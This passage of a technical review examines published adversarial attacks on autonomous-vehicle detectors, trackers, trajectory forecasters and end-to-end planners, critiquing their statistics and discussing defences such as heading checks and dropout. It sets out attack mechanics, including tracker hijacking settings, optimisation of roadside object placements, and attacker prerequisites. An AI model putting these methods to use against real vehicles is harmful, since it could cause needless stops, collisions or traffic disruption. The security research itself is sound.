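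A person would also probably struggle to carry out S-ATTack by walking. Unlike a car, a pedestrian could easily make the movement, because shifting two consecutive positions 4 cm in opposite directions takes an additional sideways acceleration of only 0.75 m/s². But the person would have to place each step to within a few centimetres, and a camera-based system with an average error of 20 cm would not record the path accurately enough for the attack to work as computed. S-ATTack is therefore better evidence that a forecaster is fragile than that pedestrians could deliberately deceive an AV.

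### Attacks on newer pedestrian forecasters

Later studies attacked more recent forecasters but went back to measuring displacement instead of collisions. *TrajPAC* tests Trajectron++ and three newer forecasters, AgentFormer, MemoNet and MID, on 15 pedestrian histories. It allows a shift of 3 cm in each coordinate for everyone in the scene at once. A forecaster fails if the ADE of the best of its 20 predicted futures can exceed 1 m. The study found failures in 13 of the 15 cases for AgentFormer but only two for MemoNet, although their errors on the unperturbed histories were nearly the same, at 0.39 m and 0.40 m.

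Some of those failures may have little to do with the 3 cm changes. These forecasters draw their futures at random, and the study ran them on thousands of altered histories, so an unlucky set of 20 futures could exceed 1 m even without a perturbation. This might also explain why projected gradient descent reproduced only some of AgentFormer's failures. Running the forecasters on the unaltered history equally often would separate the two effects.

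The linear function fitted in *TrajPAC* also provides an attack that needs no gradients. The sign of each coefficient shows which way to move that coordinate, so the attacker can move all of them to the limit at once. The resulting errors differed from those of projected gradient descent by an average of 0.06 m for Trajectron++ and 0.18 m for AgentFormer. For small changes, an attacker who can run the forecaster many times therefore doesn't need to know its parameters.

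The most recent attacks are in *TrajRS* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026), which tested the same four forecasters. The paper mainly presents a defence that guarantees a limited error, and it uses projected gradient descent to estimate how well the undefended forecasters withstand attack. On the crowd recordings, a forecast counted as safe if the best of 20 futures had an ADE of no more than 2 m. This is a generous standard, because the normal errors were 0.21 to 0.29 m and a 2 m error could easily place a pedestrian on the pavement instead of in a traffic lane. The paper opens with an illustration of an AV that fails to slow down because it wrongly expects a pedestrian to stay on the pavement, but the experiments don't test for that error.

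No published study appears to have altered the detection boxes around pedestrians to mislead a forecaster. The closest evidence, from Bahari and colleagues, involves ordinary errors. They ran a standard detector and tracker on a nuScenes recording and gave the resulting pedestrian history to EqMotion. The forecast was far from the one based on the true positions. In the same scene, a projected gradient descent attack moved the forecast by more than 2 m. This single example can't show how often a detector's errors cause such a large change.

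Researchers have shown that altering the detection box around a car can change an AV's plan. In one case from *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion* (2026), the attack made a car's 3D box drift by 0.42 m, 0.77 m and 1.16 m over successive frames. The AV forecast that the car was moving into its path and abandoned an overtaking manoeuvre. That drift is several times the 0.2 m limit in S-ATTack, but a pedestrian's box is much smaller than a car's, so a detector might not misplace it by as much.

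## Shifted detection boxes that mislead the tracker

The attacks on cars and pedestrians described so far alter the observed history after the tracker has assembled it. An attacker can also interfere one stage earlier, by making the detector draw a box in the wrong place. The way trackers compensate for detection errors can turn a few frames of displaced boxes into a false path that lasts much longer.

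### How a box joins a path

For every new camera frame, the tracker first predicts where each known object should be. SORT, a simple tracker from 2016 that many later ones build on, assumes constant velocity. Wu, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Tracking*, give the seven numbers that such a tracker stores for each object:

$$\boldsymbol{x} = [u, v, s, r, \dot{u}, \dot{v}, \dot{s}]^{\top}$$

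These are the centre of the box (u, v), its size s, its aspect ratio r, and the rates of change of u, v and s. Camera trackers work in pixels, but the examples below use metres.

The tracker then compares the new boxes with the predicted ones. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area that two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. An assignment method called the Hungarian algorithm finds the pairing with the best total overlap, and the tracker rejects pairs that overlap too little. For two boxes 1.8 m wide and equally high, one of them a distance d to the side,

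$$\text{IoU} = \frac{1.8 - d}{1.8 + d}$$

A detection box shifted 0.5 m from its predicted position has an IoU of 0.57 with the predicted box. If the tracker requires an IoU of at least 0.3, it can still add a box to the path when the box is up to 0.97 m from its predicted position.

Finally, a Kalman filter corrects the path. It calculates the surprise e, the distance from the predicted position to the new box, and adds a share of it to both position and speed:

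$$p \leftarrow p + K_p\, e, \qquad v \leftarrow v + K_v\, e$$

A filter tuned for an accurate detector uses large values of K and follows each new box closely, while one tuned for a noisy detector relies more on its own prediction.

The tracker also keeps an unmatched path for R frames, in case another vehicle has briefly hidden the object, and starts a new path only after H frames of consistent detection, to avoid tracking spurious boxes. *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019) cites a recommendation of 2 seconds for R and 0.2 seconds for H, which is 60 and 6 frames at 30 frames per second.

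### A false speed that outlasts the attack

Suppose a car is driving straight ahead and an attack displaces its box 0.5 m to the left for one frame. The filter adds 2 m/s of speed per metre of surprise, so the path gains a false sideways speed of 1 m/s. If no box matches the path for the next second, it drifts another metre to the left. If the filter also moves the position by 40% of the surprise, the path starts 0.2 m off:

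| Time without a match | False sideways offset | Overlap with the real car (IoU) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 0.2 m | 0.80 |
| 0.5 s | 0.7 m | 0.44 |
| 1 s | 1.2 m | 0.20 |
| 2 s | 2.2 m | 0 |

After about 0.8 s, the overlap falls below 0.3. When the detector finds the real car again, its box no longer matches the old path. The false path continues until R runs out, and the real car has no path until H frames have passed.

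However, the car has to stay hidden during the drift. If its true box returns in the next frame, that box still overlaps the path well, and the correction removes almost half of the false speed. The attacker can avoid the long wait by displacing the box further and for longer. If the attacker holds the false box 0.97 m to the left of the car, the path in this example loses the real car after four frames and by then has a sideways speed of 3.4 m/s.

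No car could reach a sideways speed of 3.4 m/s in four frames, because that would take an acceleration of about 26 m/s², more than 2.5 g. A tracker could in principle reject such a path, but ordinary errors in box position also look like sudden movements, so a strict limit on acceleration would also break many genuine paths.

### The first hijacking attack

Jia and colleagues introduced this attack as "tracker hijacking" in a 2019 preprint. The attack suppresses a car's true detection box and creates a similar one, shifted as far as possible in a chosen direction while the tracker still matches it to the car's path. In a move-in attack, a parked car appears to pull into the AV's lane, which may cause an emergency stop. In a move-out attack, a car ahead appears to leave the lane, and the AV may drive into it.

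In the 2020 conference version, Jia and colleagues used 20 clips of recorded driving, ten for each kind of attack. The detector was YOLOv3, and the tracker combined overlap matching with a Kalman filter. An attack counted as successful if the car's true box no longer matched any existing path once the attack stopped. Attacks needed two to three frames on average to succeed, and nearly every attack lasting three frames did.

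Attacks on a single frame succeeded in 10 of 20 clips (50%) at one setting of the filter's assumed measurement noise and in 6 of 20 (30%) at a setting ten times lower. A lower setting makes the filter follow new boxes more closely, so the worked example suggests that attacks should succeed more often there. But with so few clips, the difference could be due to chance.

Move-in attacks generally needed fewer frames. From a moving AV, a parked car already seems to be moving away, so a false velocity towards the lane differs more from its previous motion. The recovered box is then further from the path's current position.

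Merely hiding the car worked much less well, succeeding at most about 25% of the time until the attack had lasted R frames. The tracker extends the car's path at its old speed, so the car is usually still close to the predicted position when it reappears. The exceptions came when the AV changed direction while the car was hidden.

Jia and colleagues conclude that an attack that only hides objects must succeed in more than 98% of frames, a figure that later papers repeat. It comes from 59 successes in 60 frames, so it applies to R = 60, and even there it understates the difficulty. If frames were independent, an attack with a 98.3% success rate per frame would succeed 60 times in a row only 36% of the time. With R = 5, which Jia and colleagues also tested, and the same assumption of independence, a 90% success rate per frame would hide a car for five frames in 59% of attempts. They note that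 real systems tend to use smaller values of R and H than recommended, so hiding a car may be more practical than the 98% figure suggests.

### From recorded video to a real car

The first attack's near-perfect success rate depended on the attacker being able to put a box wherever it was needed. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024) report in *ControlLoc* that the original attack could rarely make a detector produce such a box. In their reproduction, it succeeded in 8.3% of cases against the detector YOLOX and 24.8% against three others. In the version published in October 2025, Ma and colleagues add that the original experiments had specified the false boxes by hand, and that the attack never worked in their physical tests.

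The attack has to lower the detector's confidence in the true box while raising its confidence in a false one with the right position and shape, and progress on one of these tends to undo progress on the other. ControlLoc therefore adjusts the confidence scores first, until only the false box remains, and then corrects that box's position and shape. The attacker needs full access to the detector but only needs to know how much overlap the tracker requires.

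Ma and colleagues tested four detectors with four trackers on two driving datasets. They then filmed a real car carrying an adversarial pattern and ran the detector and tracker of Baidu Apollo on the footage. Finally, they tested the effect on driving in a simulator, using the complete Apollo system. The two versions of the paper report these average success rates:

| Test | 2024 preprint | 2025 version |
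|---|---|---|
| Recorded driving, altered digitally | 98.1% | 98.1% |
| Real car, filmed outdoors | 77.5% | 79% |
| Simulator, needless emergency stop | 91.3% | 96.3% |
| Simulator, collision | 71.3% | 72.5% |

On recorded driving, a successful attack took 2.8 frames on average, about the same as Jia and colleagues had found with ideal boxes. The four trackers were almost equally vulnerable. Attack success rates ranged from 96.9% to 99.4%, a difference of only four out of the 160 attacks on each tracker. The preprint describes StrongSORT as one of the more robust trackers, but successful attacks on it needed the fewest frames.

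The outdoor tests are good evidence that the attack still works when the light and background change. They are small, though, with five clips for each of eight conditions in the preprint. The success rate was 85% in bright daylight and 70% inside a car park.

The simulator results cover only part of the attack. In the preprint, Ma and colleagues modelled where a hijacked path would go, based on their outdoor tests, and fed those positions into Apollo without using the simulated camera or detector. If every run began with a successful hijack, the overall chance of a collision would be about 53%, which is the 75% outdoor success rate for move-out attacks multiplied by the 71.3% collision rate in simulation. There were no collisions or needless stops in the runs without an attack, so the false path caused the failures.

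It is less clear how long a real AV would lose track of the car ahead. With the recommended settings, the tracker starts a new path 0.2 s after the true box returns. An AV at 40 km/h travels 2.2 m in that time, and 22 m in the two seconds that a false path can survive. A short attack is therefore better suited to causing a needless stop than a collision. To cause a collision, the attacker would probably have to keep hiding the car, which would remove much of this attack's advantage over simpler ones.

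### Newer trackers and other ways to mislead them

Many trackers share this weakness. Ma and colleagues found that 87% of the 15 best trackers with public code on a standard benchmark use the same rules for starting and keeping paths. Some newer trackers have no Kalman filter or separate matching step. Instead, a neural network passes a learned description of each object from one frame to the next.

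*Out of Sight, Out of Track* (Bouzidi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested the hijacking attack on five trackers of this kind, using videos of pedestrians. It scored them with HOTA, which measures from 0 to 100 how well a tracker finds objects and keeps their identities apart. In dense crowds, hijacking lowered MeMOTR's score from 69.6 to 57.2 but MOTRv2's only from 59.6 to 58.3. On a less crowded dataset, MOTR's score fell from 58.6 to 46.1. However, all five attacks in that test lowered MOTR's score to almost the same level, so much of the drop may have had little to do with hijacking.

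Removing the Kalman filter therefore helps in some cases but creates other weaknesses. These trackers can follow only a fixed number of objects, and Bouzidi and colleagues exploited this by filling the available places with false ones. This cut MOTRv2's score in dense crowds to 29.6. An older attack that simply floods the image with false boxes lowered the score about as much, to 29.3.

Flooding the tracker with false boxes also works on conventional trackers. In a driving simulator, Wu and colleagues attacked only the detector and measured the effect on SORT and three of its successors. With YOLOv3 as the detector, the tracking score HOTA fell from 53–56 to 15–17. Another score, which subtracts the number of errors per real object from 1, fell as low as −7.7, meaning almost nine errors per real object. But a flood of false boxes doesn't let the attacker choose a particular car's path, and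 it would be much easier to notice than one displaced box.

A tracker can fail even when every detection box is correct. In *Physical ID-Transfer Attacks against Multi-Object Tracking via Adversarial Trajectory* (Wang, Man and colleagues, 2025), one pedestrian abruptly changes speed close to another. The tracker predicts steady movement, so its prediction for the first person can land on the second. If the wrong pairing of predictions and boxes has the greater total overlap, the tracker swaps the two identities and adds each person's new positions to the other's past path.

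In simulation, with paths computed against SORT, the attack always worked on SORT and worked on five newer trackers in 45 to 93% of cases. When people walked simplified versions of these paths, it succeeded at most 45% of the time, and ordinary crossing paths caused up to 20% of such errors. StrongSORT resisted the attack completely in five of the six real-world conditions, but the precisely computed paths succeeded against it in 77 to 85% of cases, so its robustness may depend on the attacker's imprecision.

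### From a false path to a false forecast

A hijacked path should be especially harmful to a forecaster because it supplies a false speed as well as a false position. In the worked example, after half a second of drift, the path is 0.7 m too far left and drifting left at 1 m/s. A constant-velocity forecaster would then predict that in another three seconds the car will be 3.7 m, or a full lane width, too far left. Swapping identities could do similar damage by giving a pedestrian someone else's history.

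None of these studies measured that error. Jia and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both argue that bad tracks lead to bad forecasts, but their experiments don't go beyond the tracker. The Apollo simulations include driving, but their results count stops and collisions, which doesn't separate the harm caused by a wrong forecast from the harm caused by the car's false current position. The evidence that box errors carry into forecasts comes from other attacks, such as the drifting 3D box in *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion* and the LiDAR attack by Lou and colleagues.

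The effect on a forecaster also depends on the tracker's settings. With R = 5, the false path in the example would drift 17 cm instead of 2 m before the tracker deleted it. Jia and colleagues found in their tests that R and H barely changed the number of frames needed for a hijack, but their definition of success doesn't include what happens afterwards. If the tracker keeps an unmatched path in memory without passing it on, the forecaster would stop receiving the false path as soon as the matching boxes stopped.

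All the attacks in this section were tested on cameras alone. A LiDAR measures a car's position directly, so a camera track that drifts a metre away from the car would conflict with the laser points. Ma and colleagues caution that fusing the two sensors may not be enough, since an earlier study fooled a combined camera and LiDAR detector through the camera alone, but they leave the effect of fusion on hijacking to future work. A separate emergency brake with its own radar could still detect a car that the camera tracker had moved out of the lane, but it would not prevent a needless stop for a car that isn't there.

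## Roadside objects that distort LiDAR boxes and forecasts

A parked car is a good test of whether errors in detection boxes cause errors in forecasts, because any predicted movement is wrong. Lou and colleagues used one in 2024 in the first physical attack on forecasting, which relied on roadside objects. They chose the box errors for their effect on the forecast, whereas tracker hijacking targets only the tracker.

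### How a parked car appears to move

A LiDAR detector infers a car's box from the shape of a cluster of points, so points from nearby objects can shift or turn the box. Lou and colleagues simulated 500 object placements in each of 100 nuScenes scenes and in one scene they had recorded themselves. Most boxes stayed within 1 m of their normal position along each axis. The headings were much less stable and fell into separate clusters, including some about 3 radians off, so the car appeared to face backwards. This reversal probably happens because the front and back of a car look alike in a sparse point cloud.

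If the box jumps 0.5 m towards the road between two frames half a second apart, the tracker records the parked car as moving at 1 m/s. Although a wrong heading alone doesn't make a parked car appear to move, when combined with this shift it will tend to make a forecaster that models how vehicles move predict that the car will travel in the direction it appears to face.

Lou and colleagues tested how much each frame matters by altering one of the five observed states at a time and adding random noise to the others. The attack tried to bring the parked car's forecast path as close as possible to the AV's planned path. Without an attack, the average distance between the two was 6.3 m:

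| Altered state | Trajectron++ | AgentFormer |
|---|---|---|
| Four frames before the present | 6.1 m | 5.9 m |
| Three frames before | 6.1 m | 5.8 m |
| Two frames before | 5.9 m | 5.8 m |
| One frame before | 3.0 m | 5.0 m |
| Present frame | 2.7 m | 3.9 m |

Lou and colleagues designed their attack around the present frame because it influences the forecast more than earlier frames do. For Trajectron++, however, perturbing the previous frame did almost as much damage as perturbing the present one, as it would for the constant-velocity forecaster.

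### Why most false forecasts are harmless

A false forecast makes the AV react only if it puts the parked car in the AV's way at the moment the AV gets there. Suppose the centre of the parked car is 12 m ahead of the AV and 4 m to the side of its path, and both cars are 4.5 m long and 1.8 m wide. The box has just jumped 0.5 m towards the road. A constant-velocity forecast then has the car moving sideways at 1 m/s, and it comes close enough to the AV's path for a collision after 1.7 s. Whether the two cars meet depends on the AV's speed:

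| AV speed | AV is alongside the car | Predicted collision |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s | 1.5 to 3.3 s from now | Yes |
| 7.5 m/s | 1.0 to 2.2 s from now | Yes |
| 10 m/s | 0.75 to 1.65 s from now | No, the AV has just passed |

The AV's speed also changes the false movements recorded in the car's history, because the same objects distort the box differently from different viewpoints. Half a second ago, an AV travelling at 5 m/s saw the car from 2.5 m further back, and one travelling at 10 m/s from 5 m further back. In an early trial, Lou and colleagues tried many placements at one speed and found an effective one, but its false forecast no longer threatened the AV when it approached faster.

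### Working backwards from the forecast

To make the attack less sensitive to speed, Lou and colleagues chose a fixed point on the road, the attack point, and aimed to mislead the forecast made there. An AV at that point has the same view of the parked car whatever its speed, so the attack always distorts the latest box, which matters most, in the same way, and only the earlier boxes vary.

The first stage looks for an error δ in the latest position and heading that would bring the forecast close to the AV's plan at many speeds:

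$$\min_{\delta}\; \mathbb{E}_{v}\Big[\lVert \hat{Y}_v - P_v \rVert + \min_{b \in B} \lVert \delta - b \rVert_1\Big]$$

Here $\hat{Y}_v$ is the parked car's forecast path when the AV travels at speed v, $P_v$ is the AV's plan, and B is the set of box errors that simulated objects have produced. The first term moves the forecast into the AV's path. The second keeps the search close to errors that real objects could cause. The attack keeps only errors that lead to a predicted collision.

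The second stage is a search for an arrangement of objects that produces one of these errors. Splitting the problem this way is far faster than testing arrangements one by one on the whole driving system, because the attacker can use gradients through the forecaster but not through the full chain from objects to boxes to history.

### Results on recorded scenes

The main experiment used 100 nuScenes scenes in which the AV approaches a parked car. Lou and colleagues added simulated LiDAR points for the roadside objects and varied the AV's speed from 0.5 to 1.5 times the recorded speed. The driving system used separate detection and tracking models, Trajectron++ for forecasting, and a model predictive control planner.

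When the attack used 2,000 queries to a copy of this system, 63% of the parked car's forecasts collided with the AV's original plan. The average distance between forecast and plan fell to 4.7 m, and the AV's new plan differed from its original one by 2.2 m on average. A brute-force baseline, which tried many placements and kept the best, performed worse with 2,000 queries than the two-stage method did with 400.

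The collisions are all predicted, not real, because the car is parked. The 63% is therefore the share of forecasts that would give a planner a reason to react. Lou and colleagues also classified 400 plans made under a weaker attack, limited to 100 queries, to see how the planner reacted. More than half of the plans involved sudden braking, sudden acceleration or a lane change, all of which the researchers call hazardous.

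Their thresholds are low, however. A plan counted as sudden braking if it fell more than 2 m short of the original. If the plan covers 3 s, a deceleration of less than 0.5 m/s² is enough, and passengers would barely notice it. A sideways change of 1 m counted as a lane change, although it would leave most cars in their lane. The result shows that the false forecasts often changed the planner's output, but not how often the change was dangerous.

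Arrangements computed for Trajectron++ also worked to some extent on AgentFormer, with a predicted collision rate of up to 31%.

### Tests with a real car

For the physical tests, Lou and colleagues drove a LiDAR-equipped test car past a parked car with objects around it. They had chosen the arrangement using data from a rehearsal drive at 5 km/h. A run counted as a success if the attack changed the test car's plan by more than 1 m on average:

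| Parked car's side | Test speed | Successful runs | Average change in plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 5 km/h | 5 of 5 | 1.4 m |
| Left | 10 km/h | 4 of 5 | 2.0 m |
| Right | 5 km/h | 4 of 5 | 1.2 m |
| Right | 10 km/h | 5 of 5 | 1.8 m |

Randomly placed objects failed in all ten runs, which is strong evidence that the arrangement matters and that a real LiDAR can pick up the distortion. The two-stage method's advantage over brute-force search is less certain. On the left side, the two-stage method succeeded in nine of ten runs and brute force in six, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

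The tests are weak evidence of danger on the road because they took place at walking and jogging speeds. A car braking hard from 10 km/h stops in about half a metre. The driving software also seems to have processed the sensor data only after the test car had recorded them, so the car probably never carried out the planned emergency stops. The dataset experiment covers city traffic speeds but uses simulated objects, so neither experiment tests real objects at those speeds.

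Small changes in the set-up weakened the attack. These tests, again with five runs each, used the left-side scene at 5 km/h, where the unchanged attack had succeeded every time:

| Change | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Objects rotated | 5 of 5 |
| Objects moved by 0.1 m | 3 of 5 |
| Objects moved by 0.3 m | 1 of 5 |
| AV's path shifted 1 m to the left | 2 of 5 |
| AV's path shifted 1 m to the right | 3 of 5 |

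Lou and colleagues attribute the tolerance for small movements to the detector dividing space into cells about 0.1 m wide. A point that moves within its cell changes the detector's input little, but one that crosses into another cell may change the box. An attacker could probably place objects accurately enough but cannot control where in its lane the AV drives.

The effect is also brief. Once the AV has passed the attack point, the distorted frame moves into the older part of the history, which influences the forecast less. An AV that braked there might therefore drive on normally a moment later.

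### Making the effect last longer

Yu, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Enduring, Efficient and Robust Trajectory Prediction Attack in Autonomous Driving*, tried to remove the attack's dependence on one moment and one exact point. Their method, OMP-Attack, applies the single-frame attack to the present frame and each of the four before it, treating each as the latest. It then searches for an arrangement of objects that reproduces the whole sequence of box errors. The search treats each object as a single point, so the result depends less on the object's size and orientation.

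Yu and colleagues used the same driving models as Lou and colleagues, on 50 nuScenes scenes:

| Method | Distance from forecast to AV's plan | Change in AV's plan | Predicted collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 8.9 m | 0 m | 0% |
| Brute-force search | 8.2 m | 1.0 m | 27% |
| Lou and colleagues' method | 7.2 m | 1.2 m | 42% |
| OMP-Attack | 6.4 m | 2.4 m | 64% |

Yu and colleagues report a 47% improvement in distance, which compares how much each attack reduced the distance from its normal 8.9 m. The distance itself is only 11% shorter than with the older method.

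The collision rates are also less stable than they appear in the table. The search uses a particle swarm, and when Yu and colleagues varied the number of particles from 5 to 20, the rate went from 50% to 64%, then 44%, then 68%. Changing the particle count shouldn't affect the rate so irregularly, so the variation is probably mostly noise, and it is as large as the reported advantage over the older attack. OMP-Attack does better on the other two measures at every particle count, so it is probably stronger, but by an uncertain margin.

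OMP-Attack was also tested at the three time steps before the AV reaches the attack point, to see whether the effect lasts. Averaged over all four steps, the predicted collision rate was 53% for OMP-Attack and 26% for the older method. This shows that the false forecasts begin earlier, but it doesn't address the weakness Lou and colleagues identified, that the effect fades after the attack point. The test also used a recorded approach, so the AV kept going even when an earlier forecast should have made it brake. Braking would have changed its speed and when it reached the later positions.

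The clearest gain is in tolerance to the AV's exact position. Yu and colleagues moved the AV up to 1 m away from the attack point, forwards, backwards and to either side, and averaged the results:

| Distance from attack point | Lou and colleagues' method | OMP-Attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 42% | 64% |
| 0.1 m | 48% | 72% |
| 0.4 m | 20% | 66% |
| 1 m | 12% | 62% |

They argue that an offset of 0.1 m is enough to make the older attack ineffective, because the average distance between forecast and plan rises from 7.2 m to 10.3 m. But the predicted collision rate also rises slightly at that offset. The collision rate is the better measure here, because a few forecasts that point far away from the AV can raise the average distance while others still cross its path. Judged by collision rate, the older attack becomes much weaker somewhere between 0.2 m and 0.4 m.

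OMP-Attack has no such advantage against a forecaster it was not computed for. On AgentFormer, its predicted collision rate was 26%, compared with 28% for the older method, a difference of one scene in 50. Yu and colleagues say it transfers better because it moved the forecasts and plans further. They report no physical test, so its greater tolerance has not yet been shown with real objects and a real LiDAR.

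### What the attacker needs

Both attacks assume that the attacker has a working copy of the AV's detector, tracker and forecaster. Lou and colleagues suggest that an attacker could trick the manufacturer's engineers into revealing the models, or reverse-engineer an identical car. The attacker can then run the queries offline on that copy instead of making hundreds of visits to the roadside. The results on AgentFormer suggest that a partly wrong copy might still be of some use, but those tests changed only the forecaster. Nobody has tested a copy with the wrong detector, although the detector is the part the objects have to fool.

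The attack also assumes a rehearsal drive, in which the attacker drives a LiDAR-equipped car past the parked car to record how it looks from the road. In the physical tests, the same car made the rehearsal drive and then served as the AV, so the sensor and its mounting matched perfectly. A different LiDAR, or the same one at a different height, would record different points, which could matter a great deal with cells only 0.1 m wide. The parked car must also stay in place between the rehearsal and the attack, which attackers can ensure by using their own car.

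Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of sensor attacks on autonomous vehicles, conclude that the attack by Lou and colleagues also works only if LiDAR dominates when the AV combines its sensors, and only in certain scenes. They credit it as the first physical demonstration of an attack on forecasting. Of the 59 attacks on detection or localisation that they reviewed, researchers had tested only 4 on systems that combine sensors. A camera would still show a stationary car, and a radar could directly measure most of any real movement towards the AV. Lou and colleagues think that suitably shaped and patterned objects could fool camera and LiDAR together, but they did not test this.

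On the other hand, the attacker doesn't have to drive precisely, as attacks by a moving car require, or be present when the AV arrives. An arrangement of objects that worked could affect every AV of the same model that passed in roughly the same position. This makes the attack better suited to disrupting traffic than to harming a particular person, and Lou and colleagues list causing traffic jams as one possible motive.

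### Checking the boxes before forecasting

*Adversarial Perspectives on Security in AI-Driven Autonomous Driving* (2025), a doctoral thesis that includes this attack, traces the weakness to prediction and planning modules that accept boxes without checking them. Lou and colleagues propose a simple check based on heading. A car with wheelbase L, moving at speed v with its wheels turned by at most $\theta_{\max}$, can change its heading between two frames by no more than

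$$\Delta h_{\max} = \frac{v\,\Delta t\,\tan\theta_{\max}}{L}$$

With the check's settings of 2.5 m and 1 radian, a car that appears to move at 2 m/s can turn by at most 0.62 radians in half a second. A box that suddenly faces backwards turns by about 3 radians, which exceeds this limit. If at least two frames exceed the limit, the check replaces the suspect states with ones calculated from the car's earlier movement.

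The check flagged 178 of 400 attacked scenes and reduced the predicted collision rate from 40% to 25%. It missed more than half of the attacks partly because many box errors shift the car without turning it much. The steering limit is also loose, since the front wheels of most cars turn by well under 1 radian. A tighter limit would catch more attacks but might also reject more ordinary detection errors. The paper doesn't report how often the check flags unattacked scenes, where detectors also sometimes reverse a car's heading.

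PercepGuard, an existing consistency check, flags boxes whose motion is unusual for their object class. It flagged only 4 of the 400 scenes because the distorted boxes still moved much like a car's. Retraining the forecaster on attacked histories reduced the collision rate only to 35% and slightly increased the final error under normal conditions, from 2.18 m to 2.22 m.

Adding randomness to the detector worked best. Monte Carlo dropout runs the detector several times with different parts of the network switched off, so the objects no longer produce exactly the box error that the attacker computed. Five runs reduced the collision rate to 18%, but the extra computation makes the method hard to use in real time. Lou and colleagues did not test an attacker who plans for any of these defences. Such an attacker could, for example, avoid the heading check by using only box errors that barely change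 the heading, though fewer arrangements of objects would then work.

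## Attention-guided and collision-seeking attacks on end-to-end planners

Two attacks from 2026 alter the camera images that an end-to-end planner uses. Adversarial Flow Matching disturbs the parts of the image that the planner relies on, while DERAIL pushes the planner towards a dangerous path.

### How a planner weighs what is in view

Most recent end-to-end planners contain a Transformer, a network that divides an image into small regions called tokens and combines information from all of them. For each token $k$, it computes a content vector $v_k$ and a key vector $h_k$. It then compares the keys with a query vector $q$, which depends on the part of the plan being computed:

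$$w_k = \frac{\exp(q^{\top} h_k / \sqrt{n})}{\sum_j \exp(q^{\top} h_j / \sqrt{n})}, \qquad \text{output} = \sum_k w_k v_k$$

Here $n$ is the length of the vectors, and the $w_k$ are the attention weights, which add up to 1. Suppose the score inside the exponential is 3 for a pedestrian, 2 for the car ahead, 1 for the road and 0 for the sky. The pedestrian then gets 64% of the weight and the car 24%. If a change to the image lowers the pedestrian's score to 1, the pedestrian's share falls to 20% and the car's rises to 53%. The output now contains much less information about the pedestrian, even though the pedestrian is still clearly visible in the image.

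Real planners repeat this step many times, so no single weight shows how much a pedestrian affects the final path. But where a planner attends seems to matter for safety. *Perceive, Attend, and Drive* (2020) describes a planner that learned which parts of its surroundings to process. It had fewer collisions than versions that attended to everything, to the whole road, or only to vehicles or nearby space.

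Unlike these weights, which are all part of the planner, the attention in S-ATTack, by Saadatnejad and colleagues, is part of the attack. The attack uses it to choose which predicted collision to aim for.

### Adversarial Flow Matching

Zeng and colleagues tested their attack on two planners. TransFuser uses attention to combine camera and LiDAR data. SimLingo, a vision-language-action model, passes image tokens to a language model that helps produce the driving plan.

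An encoder first compresses the image into a code, and a generative network traces the code back to noise that could have produced it. Instead of editing pixels directly, the attack adds one small change to this noise and another to the step that turns the noise back into a code. A decoder then produces the altered image. The attack needs 50 rounds of gradient search to find the right changes, although generating the image takes a single step.

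The search makes the Transformer's features differ as much as possible from those of the original image. One part of the loss triples the weight of the lower 45% of the feature map, where the road usually is. The other part uses the planner's own attention:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{attn}} = \sum_k \text{softmax}(A_k / \tau)\, \lVert F_k^{\text{adv}} - F_k \rVert^2$$

Here $F_k$ and $F_k^{\text{adv}}$ are a token's features before and after the attack, $A_k$ measures how much the planner relies on that token, and $\tau$ is 4.5. A third term keeps the spread of values in the altered code close to that of the original, so the image still looks natural.

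Zeng and colleagues describe $\tau$ as sharpening the attention, but dividing by a number above 1 flattens it. How much it does so depends on whether $A_k$ holds the raw scores or the finished attention weights:

| Region | Planner's attention weight | Attack's weight, from raw scores | Attack's weight, from attention weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 64% | 34% | 27% |
| Car ahead | 24% | 27% | 25% |
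| Road | 9% | 22% | 24% |
| Sky | 3% | 17% | 24% |

In the second case, the attack would treat all regions almost equally. The published ablation varies only the perturbation limit, so no experiment tests whether removing the attention term weakens the attack. The results show that disturbing a Transformer's features can mislead a planner, but not that following its attention strengthens the attack.

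### What access the attack needs

Zeng and colleagues call their method a grey-box attack because it uses gradients only from the Transformer, and they argue that an attacker needs to know little more than that the planner contains one. But computing those gradients normally requires the Transformer's parameters. An attacker might have them if a manufacturer had built its planner on a public vision model and changed it little.

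The transfer tests show how well the attack works without access to the target planner. Images computed on SimLingo succeeded against TransFuser in only 12.8% of cases, barely more than the 12.6% for DiffAttack, an older diffusion-based attack. Images computed on TransFuser succeeded against SimLingo in 46.7% of cases, but all six attacks in the comparison scored between 45% and 51%. One of them, the colour-changing attack NCF, had succeeded in only 32% of daytime scenes when computed on SimLingo itself. Because NCF did better without access to SimLingo than with it, something other than the attacks probably caused many of SimLingo's failures. SimLingo may have trouble even with unaltered images from TransFuser's dataset.

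### Larger errors, or less visible ones

In the open-loop tests, an attack succeeded if it caused a collision, a departure from the road or a large enough deviation from the lane:

| Attack | TransFuser, complex scenes | TransFuser, common scenes | SimLingo, day | SimLingo, night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 85% | 92% | 95% | 97% |
| DiffAttack | 61% | 60% | 60% | 59% |
| Adversarial Flow Matching | 69% | 88% | 87% | 86% |

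Ordinary projected gradient descent was more successful than the new method, Adversarial Flow Matching, in every setting, but its changes were easier to see. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical images, its daytime images for SimLingo scored 0.80, compared with 0.96 for Adversarial Flow Matching. It would be useful to know how the planners respond to unperturbed images that have gone through the encoder and decoder, since compression alone changes an image slightly.

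The closed-loop test used SimLingo on ten simulated routes, with an altered image in every tenth frame. Here FGSM is an attack that takes a single gradient step:

| Attack | Route completed | Off-road rate | Collisions per route | Routes where the AV got stuck | Image similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% | 0 | 0% | – |
| FGSM | 42% | 15% | 2.7 | 70% | 0.51 |
| PGD | 23% | 16% | 2.4 | 70% | 0.56 |
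| DiffAttack | 5% | 19% | 0.6 | 70% | 0.92 |
| NCF | 0% | 0% | 0 | 100% | 0.91 |
| Adversarial Flow Matching | 17% | 40% | 1.5 | 60% | 0.96 |

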